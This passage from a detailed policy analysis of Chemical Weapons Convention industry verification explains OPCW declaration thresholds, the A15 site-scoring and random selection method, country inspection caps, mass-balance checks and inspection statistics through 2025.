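In year 4, plant 1's 45 tonnes would not open the site to inspection on its own, but the bulk plant's solvent output does. Inspectors can therefore visit plant 1, and once on site they must concentrate on the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, particularly PSF plants.

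The result also depends on what counts as one plant, which the handbook describes as one of the most frequent sources of confusion. The handbook generally treats a building with several sets of equipment as one plant with several units. If the three PSF lines were in one building and all made the same chemical, the plant's output in Year 1 would be 75 tonnes, and the state would have to declare it. If each line made a different chemical, none of the chemicals would exceed the 30-tonne threshold.

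In May 1997, the Conference of the States Parties adopted a separate counting rule for processes with several steps. If one plant makes 120 tonnes of an organic intermediate and converts it all into 110 tonnes of an organic product, only the product counts. If a second plant on the site does the conversion, both amounts count, for a total of 230 tonnes. The difference has some logic, since two plants represent more equipment than one, but it means that a site can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how officials divide it into plants.

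### Explosives and hydrocarbons

Part IX excludes sites that made only explosives or hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen alone), without giving a reason. Hydrocarbon plants are often huge and built for a few products, so negotiators may have thought they would be of little use to a weapons maker despite their large output.

The exclusion applies to whole sites, and the excluded substances are still organic chemicals under the treaty. A petrochemical site that synthesised 500,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons and nothing else would be exempt. If it also synthesised one tonne of another unlisted organic chemical, its total under the OPCW's guidance would be 500,001 tonnes, and the state would have to declare the site. This is hard to reconcile with a concern about versatile equipment, since the extra tonne provides very little information about the rest of the site.

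### Broad ranges instead of amounts

A state reports output from these sites only in ranges. For sites above 200 tonnes, it reports total output as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. For each PSF plant, it reports approximate PSF output in the same ranges, except that the lowest is split in two at 200 tonnes.

In Year 4 the example site would report a total of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes and "under 200 tonnes" for plant 1. The bulk plant's output could then rise from 5,000 to 9,000 tonnes without changing the declaration.

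Ranges suit a class with thousands of sites because companies do not need precise accounts of every product, and competitors learn little from a leaked form. But ranges give the Secretariat little information for choosing which sites to inspect. Mathews noted in 2008 that inspectors had visited some sites that were not relevant, and he attributed this to the limited information declared about "main activities". He proposed that states also declare the production processes a site uses and whether its plants are dedicated or multipurpose. Exact tonnages would have helped much less, because inspectors can learn no more from them than from ranges about what a plant could make.

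Declarations with little detail also make mistakes hard to spot. Some states declare companies that buy the active ingredient of a medicine or pesticide and only blend it, although blending involves no synthesis. Others declare sulfuric acid as a PSF chemical because it contains sulfur, overlooking that it has no carbon. According to the OPCW's handbook, such errors are usually discovered only when inspectors arrive, and they have caused a large proportion of unnecessary inspections of these sites. The OPCW advises companies preparing for a visit that inspectors may ask for a chemical's safety data sheet to settle whether it is organic or a PSF chemical.

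The handbook now asks states to describe a site's main activities by the production that makes it declarable, so that such mistakes are easier to spot. Previously, states described the final goods, so a site that only blended pesticides could look much like one that synthesised them.

Out-of-date lists also cause wasted visits. If a state sends no update on a site, the Secretariat assumes the site is still producing at the level last declared. Some National Authorities thought leaving a site out of the update removed it from the list. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that states replace the whole list every year. Most states now do, and fewer visits are wasted for this reason.

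### Polymers and other borderline chemicals

The treaty's definition covers "discrete" organic chemicals, identifiable by name and, where known, by structure. Plastics fit it poorly because they are made of polymers, which are long chains of repeated small molecules called monomers, and a batch usually contains chains of many lengths. This is plausibly why the Conference decided in 1997 that polymers do not count, even if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

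Monomers count if they meet the definition, so two factories that each sell 5,000 tonnes of the same plastic may fall under different obligations. The state must declare a factory that synthesises its own monomer, unless the monomer is a hydrocarbon, but need not declare one that buys the monomer and only joins it into chains. This distinction serves the purpose of Part IX fairly well, because a factory that makes its own monomer has the equipment for an additional kind of chemistry.

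The Conference also excluded oligomers, which are short chains, but states have never agreed on how long a chain must be to qualify. The OPCW's handbook recommends a general minimum of three repeating units, but it treats a three-unit molecule that cannot grow further as an ordinary organic chemical.

Chemists usually consider sodium cyanide inorganic, but it counts towards the 200 tonnes because it contains carbon and the treaty's definition does not exclude it. Compounds made only of carbon and a metal do not count.

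### Whether fermentation is synthesis

The unresolved dispute is whether "produced by synthesis" covers chemicals made by biological processes. In fermentation, one such process, yeast or bacteria turn sugar into another chemical. Others use enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. Neither Part IX nor the handbook's definitions for these plants answer the question. According to the OPCW's 2014 report, governments have answered it differently in their declarations.

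Biological production was already commercial when negotiators wrote Part IX, and it has grown since. By 2014 companies were making several chemicals, including lactic acid, this way at more than 50,000 tonnes a year. The report cited a trade forecast that biological processes would account for about a tenth of chemical production by 2020.

The working group concluded that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, and the Scientific Advisory Board endorsed this in 2012. Other parts of the treaty support this reading, since the definition of a toxic chemical applies however the chemical is made, and a biological reaction counts as production for Schedule 2. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, had reported that a workshop of officials and scientists in Bratislava took a similar view of toxic chemicals,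 that the product mattered rather than the method of production. A narrower reading would also treat competitors unequally, because a company that made 1,000 tonnes of a solvent from oil would appear on its state's list, while a rival that made the same solvent from sugar might not.

However, Part IX adds the words "by synthesis", which could mean something narrower than production in general. The broad reading also covers unlikely sites such as breweries, because alcohol is an organic chemical and unlisted chemicals have no low-concentration exemption. A brewery making about 5.1 million litres of 5 per cent beer a year would exceed 200 tonnes of alcohol. The working group recognised this difficulty and suggested that there might be scientific grounds for detailed exemptions, for example for makers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels.

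A more serious objection is that fermentation plants may not pose the risk that Part IX addresses. The group found no known advantage in making nerve or blister agents biologically. Natural processes can form compounds of phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine, but the group did not identify any industrial use of those processes to make PSF chemicals. In 2008 the OPCW's Director-General had already cautioned that the rules for these sites were designed for plants unlike those where chemistry and biology were merging.

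The greater biological danger is probably toxins that kill in microgram doses. The group thought that biological processes might be effective for making enough of these for a weapon. But a plant could make that much while staying far below the 200-tonne threshold, so counting fermentation as synthesis would do little to reveal such a plant.

The best case for the broad reading is therefore consistency between states and companies, and it depends on sensible exemptions. Whether the broad reading would also improve security depends on how easily someone could convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern. The working group did not know how easy this would be and advised the Secretariat to study it. It also raised the possibility of changing the thresholds for these sites, and expected the Board's separate group on verification to take up the matter. That group reported in June 2015,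 according to a later OPCW paper.

Governments were still discussing the subject nine years later. The OPCW lists "bio-mediated processes and highly active pharmaceutical ingredients" among the topics of the 2024 Industry Cluster consultations, but does not report an outcome.

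## Choosing which of those plants to inspect

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a briefing for diplomats, lists 4,278 OCPFs open to inspection and a budget for 169 visits in 2015. The Technical Secretariat therefore uses a computer program to draw sites at random. A site's chance of selection depends on what it makes, how many plants it has and which country it is in. The treaty also limits how many visits each country can receive.

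### The cap on each country

Paragraph 13 of Part IX, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets one limit for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together, so inspecting a phosgene producer counts toward the same limit as inspecting a pesticide plant. In a calendar year, a country may receive at most three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in both groups, up to a maximum of 20. Negotiators included the cap in the compromise that opened OCPFs to inspection.

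| Declared sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Most inspections in a year | Highest possible rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,200 | 63 | 20 | 1.7% |

Up to 340 sites, every 20 additional sites allow one more inspection. Sites beyond 340 don't raise the limit, so the largest industries have the lowest maximum inspection rate per site. Inspectors would need at least 60 years to visit all 1,200 sites in the last row.

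The cap matters in India, which declared 39 Schedule 3 sites and 574 OCPFs in the latest year of a chart by its NACWC. Three plus 5 per cent of that total would allow 33 inspections, but the cap allows 20, or about one for every 31 sites. The OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. That is an average of about 18 a year since the treaty entered into force, counting all industry inspections, including those at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which the cap does not limit.

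When the program selects more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat reassigns the surplus inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows the effect on the plan for 2022. Applying the cap lowered the correlation between a country's number of inspectable sites and its number of selected sites from 0.98 to 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Asian countries had 59 per cent of the inspectable OCPFs but 51 per cent of the planned inspections.

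### From a draw of countries to a draw of sites

Part IX requires the Secretariat to choose OCPFs at random, weighting the selection by a fair geographical spread of inspections, the information it holds about each site, and proposals from member states. The Secretariat has had to select sites without the proposals because member states have not agreed on how to make them.

When these inspections began in 2000, the program first picked a country, with every country equally likely, and then picked a site there. If all sites within a country had also been equally likely, a site in a country with two of them would have been 500 times as likely to be picked as a site in a country with 1,000. In 2007 the Director-General introduced a single draw of sites, for inspections from 2008 on. The odds then depended partly on how many sites a country had and how relevant they were to the treaty.

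The Director-General revised the draw again in note S/962/2011, the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011). The revision took effect in January 2012 as an interim measure, until governments agree on a permanent one.

Two ambassadors who had led consultations on the subject recommended the revision. They wanted better targeting "without the need for States Parties to provide additional information in declarations". The Secretariat therefore had to estimate each site's relevance from the brief declarations it already received.

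### Scoring a site

The estimate is the A15 score, which multiplies five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

The exponent of 1.5 applies only to N, the number of plants.

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals, including PSF plants | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly output | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000; 1 for 10,000 or more |
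| G | Product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | PSF plants | 7 if the site has at least one; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since the last one, divided by 10 |

The exponent makes the score rise faster than the number of plants. Four plants contribute a factor of 8, and nine plants a factor of 27. A site with many plants probably has a wider range of equipment, but the factor depends on how the state counts plants. Three production lines contribute a factor of 1 if the state declares them as one plant, and about 5.2 if it declares them as three.

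Sites in the middle band of output score highest. The OPCW gives no reason in its note, but a site that makes more than 10,000 tonnes a year is often a bulk producer whose equipment suits one product, while a site in the lowest band may have little capacity. Output can change the score by a factor of three at most, while the product group and PSF plants can each change it by a factor of seven. Tonnage determines whether an OCPF is open to inspection but has much less influence on its chance of selection.

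The product groups are numerical codes that states use to describe a site's main activities. Codes 515, 541, 542 and 591 have the top value of 7. The codes appear to follow the United Nations' trade classification, in which those four numbers cover certain complex organic compounds, medicines and pesticides. Soap and fertiliser have a value of 1.

An earlier version of the score, A14, dates from 2000 and uses the same formula. For A15, the Secretariat changed only the values for product groups, to make the score match inspectors' findings more closely.

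The following table works out the score for three invented sites, with the pesticide maker shown before and after an inspection.

| Site | N^1.5 | M | G | P | A | A15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plant, 50,000 tonnes of a bulk solvent, never inspected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One plant, 5,000 tonnes, middle product group, never inspected | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Pesticide maker with four plants, one of them PSF, 5,000 tonnes, never inspected | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1,176 |
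| The same pesticide maker, three years after an inspection | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.3 | 353 |

If the solvent maker's output fell from 50,000 tonnes to 5,000, its score would triple. In its performance reports, the OPCW classes a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low. About half of all inspectable OCPFs are in the low class.

### Four pools

The program draws sites from four pools rather than from one list of scores. For each country, the Secretariat ranks the OCPFs that have never been inspected by score and divides them into thirds. The highest-scoring third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest into pool C. The Secretariat then combines every country's A sites into one international pool, and does the same for B and C. Pool D contains sites that have already been inspected.

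Some sites come under more than one part of the treaty. If inspectors have visited an OCPF only as a Schedule 2 site, for example, the Secretariat treats it as already inspected for the purposes of the draw. This makes inspectors less likely to return soon to the same company under a different set of rules.

The Director-General first sets aside a share of the year's visits for pool D. This share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and 20 per cent in 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. In 2015 that meant 34 repeat visits (pool D) and 135 first visits, about 115 of them for pool A.

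Because pools A and C are of similar size, an average site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be selected as an average site in pool C. The pools therefore account for much of the targeting, but the Secretariat ranks sites only against others in the same country. If one country has three unvisited sites that score 9, 3 and 1, and another has three that score 1,176, 147 and 49, the site that scores 9 goes into pool A and the site that scores 49 goes into pool C.

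When a country has only one unvisited site left, that site goes into pool B whatever its score, because the Secretariat rounds a third of one down to zero for pools A and C and up to one for pool B. This is probably why the median country had one site in pool B and none in the other two in the OPCW's figures for 2019 to 2022.

Factor A in the score has no effect on first visits, since it is 1 for a site that has never been inspected. It matters in pool D, where it cuts the score of a site inspected last year to a tenth.

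### Weighting the countries

Within each pool, the program gives every country geographical points and technical points. A country's geographical points are one plus half the square root of the number of sites it has in the pool. A country with 4 sites gets 2 points and a country with 400 gets 11, so a hundred times as many sites bring only five and a half times as many points. A country's technical points are one plus half the square root of the total A15 score of its sites.

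The program calculates each country's share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points. The average of the two shares is the country's chance of being selected in a single draw. Suppose a pool contains only two countries, one with 4 sites and one with 400, and every site scores 25.

| | Country with 4 sites | Country with 400 sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geographical points | 2 | 11 |
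| Share of geographical points | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Total A15 score | 100 | 10,000 |
| Technical points | 6 | 51 |
| Share of technical points | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Chance of the country in one draw | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Chance of each site in one draw | 3.2% | 0.22% |

The sites are identical in every factor the score measures, but those in the smaller country are about 15 times as likely to be selected. The cap can widen the difference if the larger country reaches it.

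The program then divides each country's chance among its sites. It splits the geographical half equally and the technical half in proportion to A15. Suppose the four sites in the smaller country score 97, 1, 1 and 1 instead of 25 each. The total is still 100, so the country's chance stays the same, but the top site now has a 7.0 per cent chance in each draw and the others have 2.0 per cent each. The top site's score is 97 times as high as the others', but its chance is only about three and a half times as high because the geographical half does not depend on the score.

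The Secretariat makes the draw in the autumn before the inspection year, after running simulations and correcting and freezing the data. For 2022, it used the declarations states had made by 5 November 2021, when the latest full year of production was 2020. An inspection at the end of 2022 could therefore be based on production from two to three years earlier. If a state declares a site late, the program may leave it out, so states that report poorly may receive fewer inspections.

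### What the draw selected from 2019 to 2022

The Secretariat reports each year on how the method has performed. The 2019 figures are for completed inspections, but those for later years are for planned ones, because the Covid-19 pandemic stopped most of the visits. Inspectors visited 55 of a planned 169 OCPFs in 2020. In 2021 they visited 38 of a planned 162, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022).

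| Year | Countries chosen for an OCPF inspection | Countries chosen for any industry inspection | High-relevance share of inspectable OCPFs | High-relevance share of OCPF inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 37 | 41 of 79 | 16% | 31% |
| 2020 (plan) | 46 | 49 of 80 | 22% | 33% |
| 2021 (plan) | 40 | 44 of 79 | 22% | 37% |
| 2022 (plan) | 41 | 42 of 79 | 22% | 40% |

The 2022 row is based on a selection of 162 OCPF inspections, although the OPCW had budgeted for 110 that year. The OPCW used 162 in its performance report so that it could compare the result with earlier years. With 110 inspections, the number of countries would probably have been smaller.

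In every year, high-relevance sites received a larger share of inspections than their share of all sites. The difference was smaller than the Secretariat expected in 2011, when it predicted that 54 per cent of inspections would go to these sites. One reason is that as inspectors visit high-relevance sites, fewer of them remain in the pools for first visits.

A second reason is that the score has little effect within a pool. In 2022, sites scoring 100 or more made up 37 per cent of pool A and 42 per cent of the sites selected from it. Sites scoring below 10 made up 14 per cent of the pool but 25 per cent of those selected, a larger share than a draw that ignored the score would be expected to produce. The extra weight for small countries probably explains this. Even if a country has only a few simple plants, the top third of them go into pool A, where they have better odds of selection than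 high-scoring sites in a large country.

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) found that the method had only "partially" achieved its goals and that the Secretariat needed to adjust the probability calculation to favour the most relevant sites in each pool. The Secretariat repeated this advice a year later. The reports on 2021 and 2022 dropped it and concluded that the method achieved its goals, although they still found that the score had no significant effect within a pool.

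The report on 2022 also contradicts itself. It first states in paragraph 17 that the method selected relatively more low-relevance sites and fewer high-relevance ones, but it states the opposite later in that paragraph and again in paragraph 20. The percentages support the later statements if the selected sites are compared with all inspectable sites. The contradictory sentences appear in all four reports from 2019 to 2022, so the Secretariat most likely copied a drafting mistake from year to year.

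### The changes of 2019

In October 2011 the Executive Council adopted guidelines on how to spread industry inspections. Sites that had never been inspected should come first. No country should go more than about eight years between inspections. Each year, at least 50 per cent, and if possible 60 per cent, of the countries with inspectable sites should receive at least one inspection.

By 2019 the OPCW was close to missing the last of these goals. The number of countries receiving OCPF inspections had fallen steadily since 2016, and only 52 per cent of countries with inspectable sites received an industry inspection of any kind. Some governments also complained that inspectors returned to the same plants too soon.

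The Secretariat changed the method that year to make it less likely, though still possible, that a site would be inspected again soon after a visit. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2021), the plan for 2020 showed the effects: the average gap between visits to the same site was significantly longer, and 61 per cent of countries with inspectable sites were due a visit. The Secretariat had warned in February 2020 that this wider spread would probably not last, and in the plan for 2022 the share of countries fell back to 53 per cent.

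The underlying difficulty is that most countries have few unvisited sites left. In all four years' reports, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had none or almost none. Another 15 were likely to reach that point within a few years, leaving only four or five with many unvisited sites. In 2022 the largest of these had up to 350 sites in each of pools A, B and C, or roughly 1,000 in total.

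This puts two of the Council's guidelines in conflict. Giving priority to unvisited sites concentrates inspections in four or five countries, but reaching 60 per cent of countries means sending inspectors back to sites they have already visited.

The cap limits how far the OPCW can follow the first guideline. Five countries can together receive at most 100 inspections a year, including Schedule 3 inspections. If the OPCW planned 162 OCPF inspections, at least 62 would have to be in countries with hardly any unvisited sites, so most of those would be repeat visits. Recent plans had instead reduced repeat visits, from 34 in 2020 to 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022.

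### Proposals by member states

The third weighting factor would let member states propose sites for inspection. In the treaty's third year, the Conference of the States Parties was supposed to decide the basis for these proposals, such as region. The 2011 method remains interim because it still leaves them out.

Proposals could add information that A15 lacks. The score uses the date of the last visit and what a state has declared about its own plants. Another government might know that a company has bought unusual equipment or hired people from an old weapons programme. At present, that government's main formal way to get inspectors into a particular plant is to request a challenge inspection, which amounts to a public accusation. A proposal that raised the plant's odds in a random draw would be much less confrontational, since nobody could be sure why inspectors had come.

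Governments also have reason to be wary of proposals, because a state could use them to burden a rival's companies or learn about their plants. Countries with many diplomats and intelligence officers could make more proposals than others. Giving each regional group a fixed share might limit this, although many important rivalries are between neighbours.

### Targeting, deterrence and equal treatment

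In its 2011 note, the OPCW described the split between the pools as a balance between targeting and deterrence. Inspectors would see the most relevant plants sooner if they visited only the highest-scoring sites each year. But the formula is public and uses the state's own declarations, so a government could work out which of its sites inspectors would not reach for decades. Keeping 15 per cent of first visits for pools B and C gives every inspectable site some chance of receiving one.

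That share seems reasonable given how rough the score is. A15 estimates what a site could make, but a government that wanted to hide weapons work might choose a plant for other reasons, such as its location or the loyalty of its staff. A draw that ignored the score would go too far, because about half of the visits would be to low-relevance sites.

Equal treatment is harder to define because it could apply to countries or to sites. If every country received the same number of inspections, as the first method was meant to ensure, a factory in a country with few sites would be inspected far more often than a similar one in a country with many. If every site were equally likely to be inspected, most inspections would take place in a handful of countries. The square roots are a compromise that gives countries with more sites more inspections, but fewer per site.

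Chance also makes the number of inspections differ between similar countries. In the plan for 2022, countries with between 105 and 160 OCPFs were due between two and nine inspections each. The cap allows a country with 120 declared sites at most nine.

The compromise is better at treating governments fairly than at deterring misuse. A government deciding whether to misuse a civil plant would consider the odds of a visit to that plant, not how many countries inspectors reach. If each country received its maximum number of inspections and inspectors never repeated a visit, in ten years they could see every site in a country with 60, but only one in six in a country with 1,200. A government with a large chemical industry also has more plants to choose from.

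The Secretariat could improve its choice of those 200 sites by ranking them by score worldwide instead of within each country, or by giving the technical half of the score more weight. Either change would move inspections towards countries with many complex plants. But some of the largest of these countries already reach the cap, so any extra visits the draw gave them would pass to other countries.

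## Checking a declared quantity at the plant

A site's class determines how thoroughly inspectors can check its figures. At a Schedule 2 site, they can trace a chemical through the plant and the company's accounts. At an OCPF, their main task is to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

### What inspectors must verify

Under Part VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors have three particular aims at a Schedule 2 site. They verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that nobody is producing one in breach of the Schedule 1 rules. They also check that the amounts produced, processed or consumed match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the Schedule 2 chemical to a prohibited activity.

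The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* lists only one particular aim for inspections at an OCPF, which is to verify the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals. The copy of Part VIII published by FAS lists the same aim for Schedule 3 sites. Inspectors at both kinds of site also have the general aim of verifying that activities are consistent with the declaration, so they can still ask whether a phosgene producer's output falls in the range its state reported.

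The narrower aims fit these sites' declarations, which are less detailed. The declarations contain no exact quantity for inspectors to confirm, and those for OCPFs also contain no named chemical to trace.

### Notice, time and access

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
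| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | Only if both sides agree that it will help | Only if both sides agree that it will help |
| Sampling for undeclared scheduled chemicals | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Average inspector-days per visit, 2024 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

A Schedule 2 visit can last four times as long as a visit to an OCPF, but it used only about twice as many inspector-days on average in 2024, based on the OPCW's totals. Some of the inspector-days probably go to travel and preparation, which a shorter visit does not reduce.

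The minimum notice for a Schedule 1 facility is 24 hours, according to India's National Authority CWC. Longer notice gives a company time to assemble staff and records but reduces surprise. Surprise matters more for checking that a chemical is absent than for checking a year's accounts, which a company would struggle to rewrite consistently in a few days. The treaty gives the longest notice at the sites where surprise would be most useful. In 2024, member states discussed increasing the notice period, but the OPCW reports no outcome.

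Inspectors also have more access at a Schedule 2 site than at an OCPF. At a Schedule 2 site they concentrate on the declared plants but can request access to other parts of the site. The state must grant it, under either the facility agreement or the treaty's rules on managed access, which let a state protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see. At an OCPF the state can manage access even to the plants that make the organic chemicals, and inspectors can see other areas only to the extent that the state agrees. An OCPF has a facility agreement only if the state asks for one.

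### Following a chemical through the plant

A visit begins with a briefing by the company. The OPCW recommends that a Schedule 2 company present its declared figures with any corrections, explain how it calculated its production capacity, and list every scheduled chemical on site, including those below the thresholds. The company should also identify any other companies inside the same fence, because their plants may not belong to the declared site.

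Inspectors can then follow the chemical through the plant. They may have access to the stores for incoming chemicals, the pipes to and from the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, and the areas for handling waste and substandard product. They do not touch or operate the equipment themselves. A tour can show whether the plant looks capable of the declared activity, but most of the chemical it handled last year is gone, so inspectors have to reconstruct the quantity from records.

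At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors generally ask for monthly and annual summaries of production, processing, consumption, imports and exports. They compare these with batch records and daily inventories to test whether the company's recording system is reliable. Certificates of analysis show the chemical's purity, which matters because only the weight of the chemical itself counts towards a threshold. Waste analyses help inspectors check for diversion.

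The OPCW's list for OCPFs is shorter. Inspectors usually request production records to check the total for unlisted organic chemicals, and batch sheets to check that the production data are consistent. They also ask for a complete list of chemicals on the site. If it includes a scheduled chemical that the state has not declared, they may ask for records showing whether the amount was below the declaration threshold. An OCPF inspection, which follows the loosest set of rules, can therefore uncover a missing Schedule 2 or 3 declaration.

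Small measurement errors rarely matter for an OCPF's total, because it is declared as a range. If a site declares 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes and its records show 5,000, the declaration is wrong only if the true output was less than a fifth or more than double the recorded figure.

### A mass balance

At a Schedule 2 site inspectors can test the records with a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical that a plant had available with the amount it can account for. For a plant that buys a chemical and consumes it, the calculation is:

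opening stock + deliveries = amount converted into product + losses + closing stock

Suppose a plant declares that it consumed 11 tonnes of a part B precursor last year. All the figures below, including the typical errors, are invented.

| Item | Tonnes | Typical error (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Deliveries | 12.0 | 0.12 |
| **Available** | **14.0** | |
| Converted into product | 10.5 | 0.21 |
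| Destroyed in waste treatment | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Closing stock | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| **Accounted for** | **13.8** | |
| **Unexplained** | **0.2** | **0.30** |

The declared 11 tonnes consist of 10.5 tonnes in the product and 0.5 tonnes destroyed as waste, which also counts as consumption. The records leave 0.2 tonnes unexplained.

To judge that gap, inspectors need to know how large an error to expect. If the five errors are independent, some will cancel out, so adding them would exaggerate the total. The usual method is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root, which here gives √0.0885, or about 0.3 tonnes. A gap of 0.2 tonnes is smaller than this and therefore unremarkable, but a gap of one tonne would be more than three times the expected error and would need an explanation.

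A gap in the balance may have an innocent explanation, and the OPCW mentions faulty calibration and destruction of the chemical as possible causes. It advises companies to calculate the balance before inspectors arrive, to find any gaps and prepare explanations. This saves time during a short visit, but inspectors then start from the company's own account of what went wrong.

A material balance can close even when the declared quantity is wrong. If the company weighs its deliveries, stocks and product on the same scale, and the scale reads 5 per cent too high, every figure will be 5 per cent too high and the balance will still close. Inspectors would notice the error only if they compared the records with a measurement from elsewhere or asked how the company calibrates the scale.

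### When a quantity is close to a threshold

The same figures give two estimates of how much the plant consumed. Opening stock plus deliveries minus closing stock gives 11.2 tonnes, and the product and waste records give 11.0 tonnes, each with an error of about 0.2 tonnes. Both estimates are well above the ten-tonne inspection threshold.

If the estimates had been 10.1 and 9.9 tonnes, inspectors could not have told whether the plant was above the threshold. Part VII has no margin of error. The consequences are fairly small, because the state has to declare the site either way and a plant that used 9.9 tonnes is about as dangerous as one that used 10.1. At the declaration threshold, the same doubt could leave it unclear whether a state had broken its duty to report.

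Measurement error matters more at large plants, even though their quantities are far above the thresholds. An error of 2 per cent is 220 kg at a plant that consumes 11 tonnes. At a plant that consumes 1,000 tonnes, the same error is 20 tonnes, or twenty times the national ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals. At a plant that produces 50,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, it is 1,000 tonnes, or five times the inspection threshold. Inspectors could be certain that these large plants exceeded their thresholds and still be unable to rule out, from the accounts alone, the loss of a militarily useful amount.

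This is a good technical reason for leaving non-diversion out of the aims for Schedule 3, although the treaty does not state this reason. It also means inspectors at the larger Schedule 2 plants have to rely more on other evidence, such as the equipment, the waste and the declared customers.

### Sampling

A sample from a storage tank or waste stream may reveal a scheduled chemical that the state has not declared, but it cannot show how many tonnes the plant made last year. At an OCPF, inspectors can send samples to an outside laboratory only if an ambiguity remains unresolved and the state agrees. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 30 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 25 countries.

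Inspectors seldom take and analyse samples. They did so in 11 of 241 industry inspections in 2015 and six of 241 in 2019. The pandemic then almost stopped the practice, with one case in 2020, none in 2021 or 2022, and one in 2023. In 2024, inspectors took and analysed samples in six of 200 inspections.

At least one of those six was at a British site making unlisted organic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). So at most five of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections included sampling and analysis, even though Part VII states that it "shall be undertaken". The OPCW's report does not explain why. In most Schedule 2 inspections, the finding that no undeclared scheduled chemical was present must therefore have rested on what inspectors saw, read and heard from staff.

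### What the inspections found

The OPCW reports the following results for its 200 industry inspections in 2024, without breaking most of them down by class.

| Result | Inspections | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainties | 0 | 0% |
| Issues requiring further attention | 11 | 5.5% |
| Recommendation to provide more information in declarations | 108 | 54% |
| OCPF found not to be open to inspection | 3 | 1.5% |

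The OPCW's report does not define these results, but an uncertainty is presumably a doubt about compliance that inspectors could not settle. Recommendations about declarations were far more common than issues needing further attention. These recommendations have some value even when the plant raises no concern, because better declarations would improve both the next selection of sites and the next visit.

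The absence of uncertainties means more at a Schedule 2 site than at an OCPF. At a Schedule 2 site, it suggests the company's records matched the declaration closely enough and inspectors found no sign of diversion. To hide a diversion, the company would have had to falsify its delivery, batch, stock and waste records so that they still agreed, which is a real deterrent. At an OCPF, it means inspectors found no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical in the areas they reached during a visit of about a day. A versatile plant could pass that inspection honestly and still be easy to convert afterwards.

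Two hundred clean inspections cannot show that every other site is clean. At the end of 2024, 5,072 facilities were open to inspection. Suppose 75 of them were breaking the rules, and inspectors chose 200 at random and never missed a violation. They would still have about a one in 20 chance of visiting none of the 75. With a single violator, the chance of missing it would be 96 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real selection is not a simple random draw and inspectors can miss things.

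The OPCW's industry inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. Besides the 49 Schedule 2 sites, they covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPFs, according to the Director-General's statement to the Executive Council in March 2026. The statement gives no breakdown of what inspectors found. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that the country received five inspections that year, all of which ended without unresolved issues. Three were at sites making unlisted organic chemicals, and one of those three included sampling and analysis. The other two were at the defence laboratory at Porton Down, one at the country's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and one at its store for old chemical weapons.

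## Measuring how much of the industry is covered

Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024. The proportion of the industry they covered depends on the share of relevant plants that governments declare, the share of declared sites that are open to inspection, and the share of open sites that inspectors visit each year. The OPCW publishes enough data to calculate the last two shares. The first is much harder to measure because it requires counting the relevant plants that governments have not declared.

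### Declared and inspectable sites

The table uses the OPCW's totals for the end of 2024. According to TASS, the Conference of the States Parties that opened on 23 November 2026 was due to review the report for 2025.

| Class | Declared | Open to inspection | Share open | Inspected in 2024 | Share of open sites inspected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 11 | 39% |
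| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 50% | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 94% | 10 | 3% |
| OCPFs | 4,617 | 4,441 | 96% | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 92% | 200 | 4% |

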